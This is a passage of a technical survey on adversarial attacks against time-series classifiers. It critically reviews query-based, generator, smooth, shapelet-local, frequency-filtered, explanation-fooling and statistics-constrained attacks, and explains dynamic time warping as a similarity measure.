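| AutoZOOM | 18.2 | 100.0 | 67.1 | 52.3 | 91.8 |
| BlackTreeS | 26.1 | 100.0 | 73.9 | 57.5 | 14.3 |

BlackTreeS clearly reduced detection, at least by this detector. Its lead in success rate is smaller than it looks, because the test set has only 88 series. On BiRNN, it fooled 23 of them and PGD fooled 20. The tree search did help, since average success on UWave fell to 27.5% and detection rose to 49.8% when Ding and colleagues chose the steps at random instead. The full attack succeeded in 70.3% of cases on the Climate dataset and 93.8% on the Eye dataset, though Eye has only two classes.

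The PGD result is suspicious because PGD uses the exact gradient, yet it did worse on the CNN than all three query attacks in the table, which had to estimate the gradient. Either PGD had poor settings or the other attacks made larger changes. The published algorithm for BlackTreeS limits each update to ±ε but doesn't limit the total, so repeated updates at the same time step could exceed the budget.

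Ding and colleagues attribute the low success on recurrent networks to the networks' strong curvature, which makes it harder to estimate the gradient by changing all values at once. Their measurements do not fit this explanation well. Changing all values at once identified 75% to 76% of the 50 most important values on all three networks in the table, but SPSA succeeded far more often on the CNN than on BiRNN. Since PGD also did badly on BiRNN, that network may be harder to fool at this budget.

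A later paper, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026), gives a fairer comparison of BlackTreeS with a gradient attack, PGD, using both as baselines. On the LowVar dataset, PGD succeeded in 84.6% of cases and BlackTreeS in 74.0%. On SeqComb-UV, PGD succeeded in 50.2% and BlackTreeS in 51.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Random noise succeeded in only 1.4% and 2.7% of cases respectively, so it can't account for either attack's success.

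Another kind of query attack does not estimate a gradient. Liu and Luo (2024), in *Score-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Using Simulated Annealing Classification*, start by moving every value up or down by ε at random. They then choose the directions again at random in one short stretch at a time, which covers 5% of the series at first and less later. The attack keeps every change that lowers the margin, which is the probability of the original label minus the highest probability of any other. It keeps a change that raises the margin by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 100 and falls by 1% per query. Keeping some of these worse changes helps the search move on from points where no single change would lower the margin.

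On OSU Leaf, a dataset of leaf outlines, the attack fooled the classifier on 40.27% of series at ε = 0.05. The successful attacks took 429 queries on average, with a median of 187. Under the published settings, T is still about 15 after 187 queries. The margin cannot rise by more than 1 before the attack succeeds, so at that temperature the search accepts even the worst change 94% of the time. If the experiments used these settings, half of the successes came from something close to trying random patterns. Liu and Luo also report that on two datasets at ε = 0.15, more than half of the successes took four queries or fewer. A comparison with random patterns of ±ε, given the same number of queries, would show how much the annealing adds.

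Liu and Luo report 100% success on UWave for both their attack and BlackTreeS, but the two tests are too different for the comparison to mean much. Liu and Luo accept any wrong label, attack the InceptionTime network and use single-channel series, whereas Ding and colleagues aimed for a chosen label among eight, on three-channel series and a different network. Their success rate also fell from 100% at ε = 0.2 to 97.57% at ε = 0.3, which suggests that the search was incomplete at the larger budget. The search tries only changes of exactly ±ε, so it can miss smaller changes that would work.

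### Trained generators

An ATN is one kind of generator, and later work trains generators in other ways. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Attack Method for Multivariate Time Series Classification Based on AdvGAN*, adapt an image method in which a second network learns to tell altered inputs from real ones, which pushes the generator towards more realistic changes. GENADA, the August 2026 attack by Baronov and colleagues, has no such second network. It trains a generator G to minimise

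J(F(X + ε · tanh(G(X))), wrong label),

where J is the usual classification loss and the target F stays fixed. All their datasets have two classes, so there is only one wrong label. The function tanh squeezes each output into the range from −1 to 1, which keeps the change within ±ε. After training, Baronov and colleagues replace tanh with the sign function, so every value moves by exactly ε, as in FGSM. They need tanh during training because the sign function has no useful gradient.

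An iterative version, iGENADA, applies the generator several times, usually 5 or 15, and moves each value by a fraction of ε each time. To save memory, training at first sends gradients back through only the last three steps, then adds one step per epoch (a full pass through the training data).

In the distilled version, the attacker first runs iFGSM on every training series and stores the changes. The generator then learns to reproduce them by minimising the squared difference, with an optional penalty on large changes. This version keeps tanh when attacking because iFGSM produces intermediate values, which the sign function cannot output. Baronov and colleagues suggest that a black-box attack could replace iFGSM in producing the stored changes, which would remove the need for gradients.

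The table gives the percentage of test series whose predicted label changed under iFGSM, GENADA and iGENADA, in that order, with ε between 0.3 and 0.4.

| Dataset | LSTM | PatchTST | ResCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | 11.3 / 18.5 / 67.4 | 67.4 / 66.1 / 57.2 | 88.7 / 45.6 / 74.4 |
| GunPoint | 82.0 / 71.3 / 77.3 | 96.9 / 77.3 / 90.7 | 98.9 / 87.3 / 77.3 |
| Strawberry | 87.3 / 78.9 / 75.7 | 89.3 / 95.1 / 90.0 | 96.9 / 97.3 / 53.0 |

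The better of the two generator attacks beat iFGSM in three of the nine cases and trailed it by 1 to 14 points in the other six. Even this comparison favors the generators, because Baronov and colleagues trained them with several architectures and report the best result for each attack, while no such selection was made for iFGSM. An attacker who cannot query the target would not know which generator to pick. PatchTST was the most reliable architecture for a generator, and the LSTM and the convolutional network were the weakest.

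The distilled generators did best when they had the most training data. On Strawberry, with 613 training series, the best ones nearly matched iFGSM, and generators built on the state-space model S4 surpassed it on two of the three targets. On GunPoint, with 50 training series, the best generators kept most of iFGSM's success, while the weaker ones lost much of it. Against the LSTM on PowerCons, iFGSM itself had changed only 11.3% of predictions, so even a perfect copy of it would be a weak attack.

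Generators are fast once trained. GENADA and iGENADA were the fastest attacks in the paper's timing comparison, which plots the times without listing them. For each series, iFGSM with ten iterations needs ten forward and backward passes through the target, while GENADA needs one forward pass through the generator. But the generator has to be trained first, and performance levelled off only after 10 to 100 epochs. On GunPoint, 100 epochs of 50 series takes 5,000 passes through the target, as many as iFGSM needs to attack 500 series. The GunPoint test set has 150 series, so iFGSM would be faster for evaluating one model on it. The generator is more useful to an attacker who has to alter a long stream of series quickly.

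Baronov and colleagues also present their attack as suitable for black-box use because it works when the generator and the target have different architectures. This is weak evidence for that, because a PatchTST generator trained through an LSTM has still had access to the LSTM's gradients. To show transfer, they would have to train the generator against one classifier and test it on another not used in training. They also don't compare their attack with query attacks, although Sokerin and colleagues had already tested one, SimBA, on datasets that include these three.

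### Choosing a route

PGD or BIM is a sensible first attack for someone testing their own model, since they have its gradient. A query attack is also worth running because it can expose errors that a stalled gradient search misses, as a generator did for the LSTM on PowerCons. For a target without gradients, such as HIVE-COTE 2.0, score queries are the natural choice if the system allows a few hundred per series. If it returns only labels, or if many queries would raise an alarm, the attacker needs a surrogate. The attacker can then train a generator on that surrogate, as Karim and colleagues did, to make each attack fast.

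Low success through a surrogate is weak evidence that the target is robust. The FCN in the heartbeat test would have seemed almost immune if Karim and colleagues had not also attacked it directly. Three checks help to find the cause:

- **Agreement on unaltered series.** The surrogate should give the same labels as the target on series that neither trained on. If it often disagrees, it needs more data or a different architecture.
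- **Success on the surrogate itself.** If the attack fools the surrogate but not the target, the problem is transfer. If it fools neither, the search may have failed or the budget may be too small.
- **Random noise of the same size.** If noise fools the target about as often, the surrogate has contributed nothing.

The substitute attack on UWave would probably fail at least one of these. It fooled BiRNN on only two of 88 series, while the detector caught every altered series, so its changes were easy to notice but rarely in a direction that changed the classifier's output. Karim and colleagues and Harford and colleagues report success rates only for the target, so it is unclear whether their students were poor copies or the ATN had trouble fooling the students. The direct attacks suggest that the students were poor copies, since the same kind of ATN did far better when it had the FCN's own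 gradient.

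## Shaping the perturbation: smooth, local, frequency-limited and statistical designs

Baronov and colleagues list smoothness among the constraints that matter more for sequences than for images or text. Some attacks build such constraints into the search to avoid the jitter that FGSM and BIM leave on smooth curves. These attacks penalise jumps, confine the change to chosen segments or frequencies, or limit summary statistics of the altered series.

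### Smooth perturbations

Pialla and colleagues (2022), in *Smooth Perturbations for Time Series Adversarial Attacks*, observed that earlier attacks leave spikes and sawtooth patterns in the series, and designed an attack that avoids them. In an extended study, Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, tested it against the InceptionTime network on all 128 UCR datasets. Their smooth gradient method (SGM) looks for the perturbation r that minimises

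−μ · D(F(X), F(X + r)) + α · ‖r‖₂ + λ · Σ |rₜ₊₁ − rₜ|.

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it measures how far the network's label probabilities have moved from their original values. The second term penalises the size of the perturbation, which has no fixed limit ε, and the third adds up the jumps between neighbouring steps. A perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 adds 0.2 per step to the third term, while a constant +0.1 adds nothing. All three weights were 1 in the main tests. The search has to start from a random r, because at r = 0 the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

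Setting λ to 0 removes the smoothness term and gives the plain gradient method (GM), so comparing GM with SGM shows how smoothing affects the attack's success rate. GM fooled the network more often than SGM on almost all datasets. Pialla and colleagues plot the success rates for each dataset but don't report the average difference. On Beef and Car, where they varied λ, more smoothing meant fewer fooled series. They suggest that spikes help to fool a network, and that smooth changes are least effective when the classes are very distinct or the series are smooth.

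Overall, SGM succeeded about as often as BIM with ε = 0.1, and on most datasets its changes had a smaller ℓ2 norm. But in the one Beef series that Pialla and colleagues plot for every method, SGM's change was the hardest to see even though it had the largest ℓ2 norm. Comparing attacks at equal ℓ2 norm would therefore not show the main advantage of a smooth attack.

Pialla and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network to tell original series from altered ones. Its accuracy was 62.0% for BIM, 56.5% for GM, 55.7% for Carlini-Wagner and 54.5% for SGM, compared with 50% for guessing. SGM was the hardest to detect, but the network's accuracy was only 1.2 percentage points lower than for Carlini-Wagner, so keeping a change small may hide it nearly as well as smoothing it. A better detector might show larger differences between the attacks.

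The penalty also allows flat stretches with abrupt edges in the perturbation, because one jump of 0.3 adds as much to it as three steps of 0.1. To compare the smoothness of finished series, Pialla and colleagues use a different formula, the average of (xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁)². The single jump adds 0.18 to the sum being averaged, while the three steps add 0.02. An attacker who wants to avoid sudden edges could penalise this quantity directly. SGM does not do this, but its series still had the best average rank for smoothness among the attacks tested.

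Networks seem to learn easily from smooth perturbations. After Pialla and colleagues retrained InceptionTime on a mixture of original and SGM-altered series, SGM did not fool it on any series in 72 of the 128 datasets. They report this test only for SGM, so the results do not show whether the retrained networks also resist GM or BIM.

A smooth change can still alter a series' true label. Pialla and colleagues checked for this on 22 datasets, using the DTW nearest-neighbour rule as a stand-in for a human judge. On most datasets, the rule gave the majority of altered series the same label as before. On EOGVerticalSignal, GunPointOldVersusYoung and MelbournePedestrian, it put every altered series into a single class, and Pialla and colleagues conclude that the true classes had changed. A mismatch in scale between the altered series and the training series would produce the same result, and seems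 a more likely explanation than a small change turning every series into the same class.

### Local perturbations

Local attacks leave most of the series unchanged and perturb the part that matters most for the label. The query attack by Ding and colleagues, described earlier, perturbs individual time steps. TSadv and SFAttack perturb a shapelet, a connected segment of the series that helps to tell the classes apart.

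To find shapelets, an algorithm cuts many candidate stretches out of the training series. It slides each candidate along every training series and records the smallest distance it finds. A threshold on this distance then splits the training set D into D₁, the series that contain something similar, and D₂, the rest. The best shapelet is the candidate with the highest information gain:

E(D) − (|D₁|/|D|) · E(D₁) − (|D₂|/|D|) · E(D₂).

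E is the entropy in bits, which is 0 for a group with only one class and 1 for an even mixture of two. If the training set has five series of class A and five of class B, a candidate that appears in all five A series and no B series has a gain of 1. One that appears in four A series and one B series has a gain of 0.28.

TSadv, a black-box attack from 2022, uses shapelets to decide where it may change the series. It searches for the perturbation by differential evolution, which mixes a set of candidates to make new ones and keeps those that work better. The search queries the classifier but doesn't need its gradients.

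SFAttack, the method in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, uses the gradient. It splits the gradient into the part inside the shapelet, g_s, and the part outside it, g_r, and moves the series in the direction

g_s/‖g_s‖ + 0.1 · g_r/‖g_r‖.

About 99% of the squared length of this direction lies inside the shapelet. SFAttack then filters out low frequencies, as described below, and repeats the process for ten iterations. The target is the class of the most similar series with a different label. But the published formula selects the series with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, so anyone reimplementing the attack should check this step.

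The segments are long for a local attack, since the experiments used shapelets half as long as the series. A much shorter segment would need larger changes. At a fixed ℓ2 norm, putting the change into half of the steps makes it 1.4 times as large at each step as spreading it over the whole series, and putting it into a tenth makes it 3.2 times as large. Pialla and colleagues point out that an attack on a single time step would need a value so extreme that anyone could see it.

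The main experiment compared SFAttack with six other attacks on three datasets and three classifiers. Each cell in the next table gives the success rate against InceptionTime in percent, followed by the reported ℓ2 figure.

| Dataset | PGD | SGM | SFAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 84.1 / 14.8 | 82.1 / 15.8 | 82.6 / 13.3 |
| UWave | 76.2 / 17.8 | 75.6 / 23.0 | 75.4 / 13.6 |
| Phoneme | 87.1 / 5.7 | 84.9 / 5.8 | 89.5 / 4.7 |

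The paper reports a reduction in perturbation size of about 17.4%. The reduction ranges from 6% to 23% across the nine tests when measured against the rival with the smallest ℓ2 figure in each test.

It is unclear what these ℓ2 figures measure. The ℓ2 norm of an FGSM change depends only on ε and the length of the series, so it should not vary between networks. Yet on the same ECG data, the reported figure is 15.8 against one network and 17.9 against another. Both are also well above the 2.5 expected for a series of 100 steps at the stated ε of 0.25. The figures may be totals over several series, or may come from data on a different scale. SFAttack's changes were probably smaller than those of its rivals, but the percentage doesn't reliably show how much smaller.

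The success rates can also overstate the attack's effect, because the paper counts any prediction that differs from the true label as a success, even if the classifier got that series wrong before the attack. This matters most on Phoneme, a dataset of speech sounds on which classifiers usually mislabel most series without any attack.

To test whether the shapelets help, the researchers replaced them with random segments of the same length on the ECG data. The success rate fell only from 82.6% to 81.9%, but the ℓ2 figure rose from 13.3 to 15.3. Shapelets therefore seem to make the perturbation smaller without making the attack more successful. This makes sense because the shapelets' locations depend only on the training data, and the network may be just as sensitive elsewhere.

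In the same test, success fell by 2.4 points when the researchers removed the rule of targeting the most similar class. The rule should have had no effect, because this ECG dataset has only two classes. Raising the probability of the wrong class and lowering that of the true one push the series in the same direction, and SFAttack does not use the length of the gradient. The drop therefore suggests that differences of two or three points between the attacks mean little.

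The edges of the segment, where the change starts and stops, can also reveal a local attack. The segment may also be in the wrong place, because a shapelet can occur at any point in a series but SFAttack uses one interval per class. If a gesture starts late in one recording, the attack may alter the pause before it.

### Fast ripples or slow drifts

SFAttack's filter uses the discrete cosine transform, which represents a perturbation of T steps as a sum of T cosine waves. The slowest is a constant, and the fastest changes sign at almost every step. SFAttack deletes the slowest quarter of the waves, those with a period of more than eight steps, and scales up the rest to restore the original ℓ2 norm.

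This is nearly the opposite of what SGM does. The next table compares how both methods treat two perturbations with the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms.

| Perturbation | SGM's jump penalty | SFAttack's filter |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 at every step | 0 | Removes all of it |
| +0.1 and −0.1 in turn | 0.2 per step, the highest possible at this size | Keeps nearly all of it |

Both designs address an artefact of FGSM, the irregular square wave it adds to a series. Pialla and colleagues consider the wave's sharp edges conspicuous, while the SFAttack paper describes its flat stretches as conspicuous because they shift the level of the curve.

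Neither paper settles the matter, because both rely on plots and formulas instead of asking people to pick out the altered series. The formulas also favour each paper's own attack. Pialla and colleagues rank attacks by smoothness, which SGM optimises. The SFAttack paper measures a perturbation's low-frequency content, which SFAttack filters out. On the ECG data, the filter lowered this measure from 5.4 to 2.4. The measure would have fallen to zero if it covered only the frequencies the filter removes, so it must be based on a wider band or on something else.

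Whether a fast or a slow change is harder to see probably depends on the data. A fast ripple stands out on a smooth food spectrum but could disappear in a recording of engine noise. A slow drift might pass unnoticed in an electrocardiogram, whose baseline often wanders as the patient breathes, but would be obvious in a signal that normally returns to exactly zero. A sensible first step is to find which frequencies the unaltered series contain and put the change at those frequencies.

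A fast ripple is also easier to remove. Averaging each value with the next one cancels a perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, but has no effect on a constant +0.1. A defender can smooth every series before classifying it, unless the classes differ mainly in fast detail. An attacker who expects this can include the smoothing step in the model when computing the gradient.

SFAttack's cutoff is set in time steps, so the frequency it corresponds to depends on the sampling rate. A period of eight time steps corresponds to 37.5 Hz in an electrocardiogram with 300 samples per second. Heart monitors often filter out frequencies above about 40 Hz, which would remove most of such a perturbation if it were added before the filter. In a movement recording with 20 samples per second, the same cutoff is 2.5 Hz, close to the rate of footsteps in brisk walking, so the "high-frequency" changes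 would overlap with ordinary movement.

The SFAttack results also give some evidence about which frequencies a heartbeat classifier depends on. The attack fooled InceptionTime on 82.6% of ECG series with the filter and on 82.5% without it, so fast waves alone were enough to fool the network. The network may also depend on slow waves, but the researchers did not test an attack limited to those. A fuller test would run the same attack on one frequency band at a time, with the same ℓ2 norm for each. The classifier is most vulnerable in the band with the highest success rate. That band may differ between electrocardiograms and brain recordings, or between two networks trained on the same data.

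### Changing the label but keeping the explanation

Some classifiers come with an explainer, a program that marks the parts of the series that contributed most to the label. A doctor who sees an unexpected diagnosis can check whether the explainer has highlighted a plausible part of the heartbeat. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (ICML 2026) shows that an attacker can get past this check. Its attack, TSEF (Time Series Explanation Fooler), is designed to produce both a chosen wrong label and a chosen explanation, usually the one that fits the original label.

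TSEF combines a local design with a frequency-based one, in two stages:

1. **A time mask, M, decides where to change the series.** It holds a number between 0 and 1 for every value. TSEF looks for the parts whose removal brings the label and the explanation closest to the attacker's goals. One penalty keeps the mask sparse, and another penalises differences between neighbouring mask values so that the selected steps form connected segments.
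2. **A frequency filter, M_f, decides how to change the selected parts.** TSEF converts them into waves with a Fourier transform, multiplies the strength of each wave by a number between 0 and 2, and converts them back. It adjusts the multipliers by following the gradients of the classifier and the explainer, and scales the result to stay within the budget.

In one formula, with 𝓕 for the Fourier transform and all products taken value by value, the altered series is

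X′ = 𝓕⁻¹(M_f · 𝓕(M · X)) + (1 − M) · X.

The filter can strengthen or weaken waves already present in the selected parts but cannot add new ones, which should help the change blend in. However, the change may spread outside the mask, because altering a wave affects every time step it covers. SFAttack has the same weakness, since it filters the whole perturbation after choosing the segment.

The researchers tested TSEF on a transformer classifier, using six datasets and three explainers. The table shows the results for the explainer TimeX++. "Success" is the percentage of series to which the classifier gave the chosen wrong label. "Agreement" is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when the explanation ranks the chosen parts above all others. LowVar is synthetic, PAM contains activity recordings from wearable sensors, and Epilepsy contains brain recordings.

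| Dataset | Success, PGD | Success, TSEF | Agreement, PGD | Agreement, TSEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 84.6 | 84.8 | 0.258 | 0.845 |
| PAM | 59.7 | 61.4 | 0.696 | 0.876 |
| Epilepsy | 19.1 | 19.9 | 0.658 | 0.912 |

On LowVar, TSEF changed the label as often as PGD and kept the explanation far closer to the chosen one. On heartbeats, it succeeded in 95.1% of cases with an agreement of 0.713. Integrated Gradients, an explainer that computes importance directly from the classifier's gradients, was harder to steer. On the synthetic dataset SeqComb-MV, TSEF reached an agreement of only 0.334 with this explainer, compared with 0.183 for PGD.

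Part of the gain comes from including the explanation in the attack's goal. The researchers also adapted ADV², an image attack that targets the label and the explanation together but has no time mask or frequency filter. On PAM, it reached an agreement of 0.820, closing more than two thirds of the gap between PGD and TSEF. The mask and filter matter more for the label. On SeqComb-MV with Integrated Gradients, success fell from 78.1% to 54.4% without the mask and to 66.0% without the filter.

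The Epilepsy result shows why the two averages should be read together. About 80% of the series did not receive the wrong label, and an unchanged explanation deceives nobody if the label also stays the same. The averages do not show the useful figure, which would be the percentage of series on which the attack both changed the label and kept the explanation above a stated level of agreement.

TSEF also needs the gradients of both the classifier and the explainer. Its budget is 10% of each series' range, so a series that runs from −2 to 2 can change by up to 0.4 at any step, four times the limit Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used on normalised data. The attack shows that a stable explanation is poor evidence of a correct label, but a person looking at the curve might still notice something wrong.

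### Limits on summary statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa drop pointwise norms because they can treat series from different classes as nearly identical. In Chlorine Concentration, a dataset they used, some series from different classes lie within a Euclidean distance of 0.3. That is about the average size of the changes their FGSM baseline made at ε = 0.3. Their attack, TSA-STAT, instead requires

|Sᵢ(X′) − Sᵢ(X)| ≤ εᵢ for every statistic Sᵢ.

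The statistics are the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square and either skewness, which measures lopsidedness, or kurtosis, which measures how much extreme values dominate. If the series has several channels, the limit applies to the channel where the statistic changes most.

TSA-STAT builds the altered series with a polynomial, X′ = a₀ + a₁X + a₂X², in which every time step has its own coefficients. It adjusts these coefficients to minimise the Carlini-Wagner loss for the chosen label plus the sum of the differences in the statistics.

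Belkhouja and Doppa prove that polynomials allow more adversarial examples than adding a fixed perturbation. This helps a universal attack, which must use the same coefficients for many series. A fixed perturbation adds the same amount to every series, whereas setting a₁ = 0.5 at some step halves each series' value there. For a single series, the polynomial has no advantage, because a suitable a₀ at each step can already produce any series. Consistent with this, universal attacks improved in experiments when the polynomial went beyond degree 0, but gained little from degree 3 onwards.

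The statistical limit has a basic weakness, which is that none of the four statistics depends on the order of the values. CBF, another dataset in the study, contains three simulated shapes: cylinders, bells and funnels. A bell rises gradually and drops suddenly, while a funnel jumps up and falls gradually. In miniature:

- bell: (0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 0)
- funnel: (0, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0)

The bell and the funnel both have a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 1.15, a root mean square of 1.53, a skewness of 0.65 and a kurtosis of 1.88. Under TSA-STAT's definition, the funnel would count as an altered bell even if every εᵢ were zero, although the true label has changed. The largest difference between them at any step is 1, so an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 would rule out the funnel.

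Normalisation weakens the limit further, because all z-normalised series have the same mean, standard deviation and root mean square, whatever their class. Only the skewness or kurtosis can distinguish them. The root mean square is redundant even without normalisation, because its square always equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation.

Belkhouja and Doppa initially considered nine statistics, including autocorrelation, which compares each value with those a fixed number of steps later and so depends on order. They kept the ones whose differences the search could most easily reduce on a sample of activity data. This is a reasonable way to get a working attack, but it does not test whether matching the statistics preserves the label. Autocorrelation would not have separated the bell from the funnel anyway, because reversing a series does not change its autocorrelation.

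The published stopping rule also has a gap. The search ends when the sum of the two losses falls below 0.1, but the label loss can go as low as −20, so a confident misclassification could offset a large difference in the statistics. Checking each statistic against its own limit at the end would catch this.

The best evidence that TSA-STAT usually preserves labels is indirect. Belkhouja and Doppa retrained classifiers on altered series with their original labels. If many of those labels had been wrong, accuracy on unaltered series should have fallen. With TSA-STAT, accuracy held steady or improved, rising from 90% to 97% for one network on Synthetic Control and from 83% to 96% for another on Chlorine Concentration. Retraining on series altered by FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner lowered accuracy.

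The transfer results are more worrying. TSA-STAT computed its changes on a convolutional network and then applied them to two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, without querying either. On eight of the nine datasets, the recurrent networks gave between 37% and 89% of series the wrong label the attacker had chosen. The exception was Character Trajectories, a dataset of pen movements with 20 classes, where they did so for fewer than 6%.

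The highest success rate, 89%, was for the LSTM on CBF, which was among the hardest datasets to attack when Rathore and colleagues ran BIM against a ResNet. The networks differ, but the much higher success rate suggests that TSA-STAT made far larger changes to the series. If some of those changes turned bells into funnels, the LSTM's prediction should have changed. Plotting the altered series would be an easy way to check, because people can recognise CBF's three shapes at a glance.

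## Measuring similarity with dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) accounts for the order of values, unlike the statistics that TSA-STAT limits. But it tolerates small delays that pointwise norms penalise heavily.

### Alignment paths and the cost matrix

An alignment path is a list of pairs (i, j), each of which matches step i of a series X with step j of a series Y. For two series of length T, a valid path follows three rules:

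- It starts with (1, 1) and ends with (T, T).
- From one pair to the next, i and j each stay the same or rise by 1.
- They cannot both stay the same.

The path therefore covers every step of both series and never goes back in time, but one step can be paired with several steps in the other series. Each path has a total, the sum of (xᵢ − yⱼ)² over its pairs, and DTW is the smallest total among all such paths.

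Two series of four steps have 63 possible paths, and two series of seven steps have 8,989, so trying them all is hopeless for longer series. The standard shortcut, as described by Holder and Bagnall (2026), in *Soft-MSM*, is to fill in a cost matrix C. Each cell C(i, j) holds the cost of the cheapest path from the start to the pair (i, j):

C(i, j) = (xᵢ − yⱼ)² + min{ C(i−1, j−1), C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1) }.

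A path can enter a cell only from the three cells whose values appear in the minimum. The first cell holds (x₁ − y₁)², and each other cell in the first row and column has only one predecessor. The last cell, C(T, T), holds the DTW distance.

Take X = (0, 0, 3, 1) and Y = (0, 2, 1, 1). Y peaks one step earlier than X, and its peak is one unit lower.

| | y₁ = 0 | y₂ = 2 | y₃ = 1 | y₄ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
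| x₁ = 0 | **0** | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| x₂ = 0 | **0** | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| x₃ = 3 | 9 | **1** | 5 | 9 |
| x₄ = 1 | 10 | 2 | **1** | **1** |

The cell for the two peaks, x₃ and y₂, has a squared difference of (3 − 2)² = 1. The smallest value in its three predecessors is 0, so the cell holds 0 + 1 = 1. Tracing the smallest predecessors back from the last cell gives the path in bold: (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 3), (4, 4). The DTW distance is 1, all of which comes from the difference in height between the peaks.

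The diagonal path, which matches every step with the same step of the other series, gives a total of 8, the squared Euclidean distance. Herrmann and Webb (2021) point out in *Amercing* that the DTW distance can never exceed this value, because the diagonal is always an available path.

### A shift and a jitter

Now take the original series (0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0) and two altered copies.

| Copy | Values | Squared Euclidean distance | DTW |
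|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted one step | (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Jittered | (0.5, −0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The shifted copy has the same peak one step earlier, so a path can match every value with an equal one. Warping does not reduce the jittered copy's distance from the original. Each of its values differs by at least 0.5 from every value in the original, so every pair adds at least 0.25 to the total, and a path needs at least seven pairs.

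The two measures rank the copies in opposite order, which is the main argument for DTW. A squared Euclidean limit of 2 would accept the jittered copy and reject the shifted one, while a DTW limit of δ = 1 would do the reverse. If a gesture that starts slightly early still counts as the same gesture, the DTW limit is closer to what the attacker needs. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same point with a small change in timing that raises the pointwise distance from 0.2 to 1.4 but leaves DTW at 0.2.

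This advantage depends on a small δ. At δ = 2, both copies fall within the DTW limit. So does every series within a squared Euclidean limit of 2, because the DTW distance is never larger than the squared Euclidean distance. Switching to DTW without lowering the limit therefore admits warped series without excluding any of the jittered ones.

DTW also does not measure smoothness. Adding 0.5 to every value of the original leaves it equally smooth but gives a distance of 1.75, the same as for the jittered copy. Some shifts also produce a distance above zero, because the path has to match the first values with each other and the last values with each other. Shifting the peak two steps earlier gives (1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The two zeros at the start of the original are then matched with the 1 at the start of the shifted copy, and the DTW distance is 2, more than for the jittered copy.

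### Choices that change the number

**Cost function and square root.** Papers use the name DTW for several formulas. *A New Lower Bounding Paradigm and Tighter Lower Bounds* (Chao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes the square root of the final cost, as Liu and colleagues do by default. *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series* (Blondel, Mensch and Vert, 2020) halves each squared difference and takes no root. Belkhouja and colleagues allow any distance measure between two steps. The next table shows how these choices change the DTW value for the jittered copy.

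| Formula | DTW of the jittered copy |
|---|---|
| Squared differences | 1.75 |
| Squared differences, then a square root | 1.32 |
| Half of each squared difference | 0.875 |
| Absolute differences | 3.5 |

A limit of δ = 1.5 would accept this copy under two of the formulas and reject it under the other two. Taking the root does not change the best path or the ranking of series by distance, but changing the cost function can change both. When differences are squared, one difference of 2 adds as much to the total as four differences of 1, while with absolute values it adds as much as two. The best cost function varies between datasets, and *Proximity Forest 2.0* (2023) lists tuning it as one of two main advances that make its classifier more accurate.

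Multiplying both series by 10 multiplies a squared DTW distance by 100, so δ is hard to interpret without the scale of the data. The distance should be measured on the same values that the classifier receives. If the attacker z-normalises the altered series again before measuring, a constant offset or a change in overall amplitude adds nothing to the distance, even though the classifier may have received the series with that change.

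DTW also grows roughly in proportion to the length of the series, according to *Soft-DTW* (Cuturi and Blondel, 2017). A squared distance of 1.75 averages 0.25 per step for a series of seven steps but only 0.0025 per step for one of 700. A single δ is therefore much stricter for datasets with longer series.

A **warping window** of w steps rules out every pair in which i and j differ by more than w. With w = 0, only pairs with i = j remain, so DTW equals the squared Euclidean distance. In an example from Herrmann and Webb, the series S, T and U each contain five 1s and one −1. Compared with its position in S, the −1 is one step away in T and two steps away in U.

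| Window | Distance from S to T | Distance from S to U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0 |

No window size gives the ranking most people would expect, with T close to S and U a little further away, because DTW does not penalize warping within the window and does not allow any warping beyond it.

The window has a large effect on how well DTW separates classes. *FastDTW is approximate and Generally Slower than the Algorithm it Approximates* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) reports nearest-neighbour error rates for UWaveGestureLibraryAll, a gesture dataset with 945 steps per series. The error rate was 5.2% with no warping (the plain Euclidean distance), 3.4% with a window of 4% of the series length, and 10.8% with unlimited warping. If the window is too wide, DTW can match one heartbeat with a dozen, for example. Across the 128 UCR datasets, the best window was rarely above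 10% of the length.

This matters for attacks because the formula that Belkhouja and colleagues use has no window. A tester who wants one can choose it by leave-one-out cross-validation, which classifies each training series by its nearest neighbour among the others and keeps the window that gives the fewest errors. Some papers give the window in steps and others as a percentage of the series length, so a report should always state the unit. If two series differ in length, the window must be at least as large as the difference. *Early Abandoning and Pruning for Elastic Distances including Dynamic Time Warping* (2021) illustrates that with a smaller window, no path can reach the final pair.

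In multivariate data, DTW can warp the channels separately or together. Separate warping finds the best path for each channel and adds up the distances. Joint warping uses one path for all channels, and the distance between two matched time points is the sum of the squared differences over the channels.

Suppose both channels of a recording contain the original series from the example. If the attacker shifts both channels by one step, separate and joint warping both give a distance of 0. If the attacker shifts only one channel, separate warping still gives 0, but joint warping gives 4, the same as the squared Euclidean distance, because no single path can undo the shift in one channel without misaligning the other.

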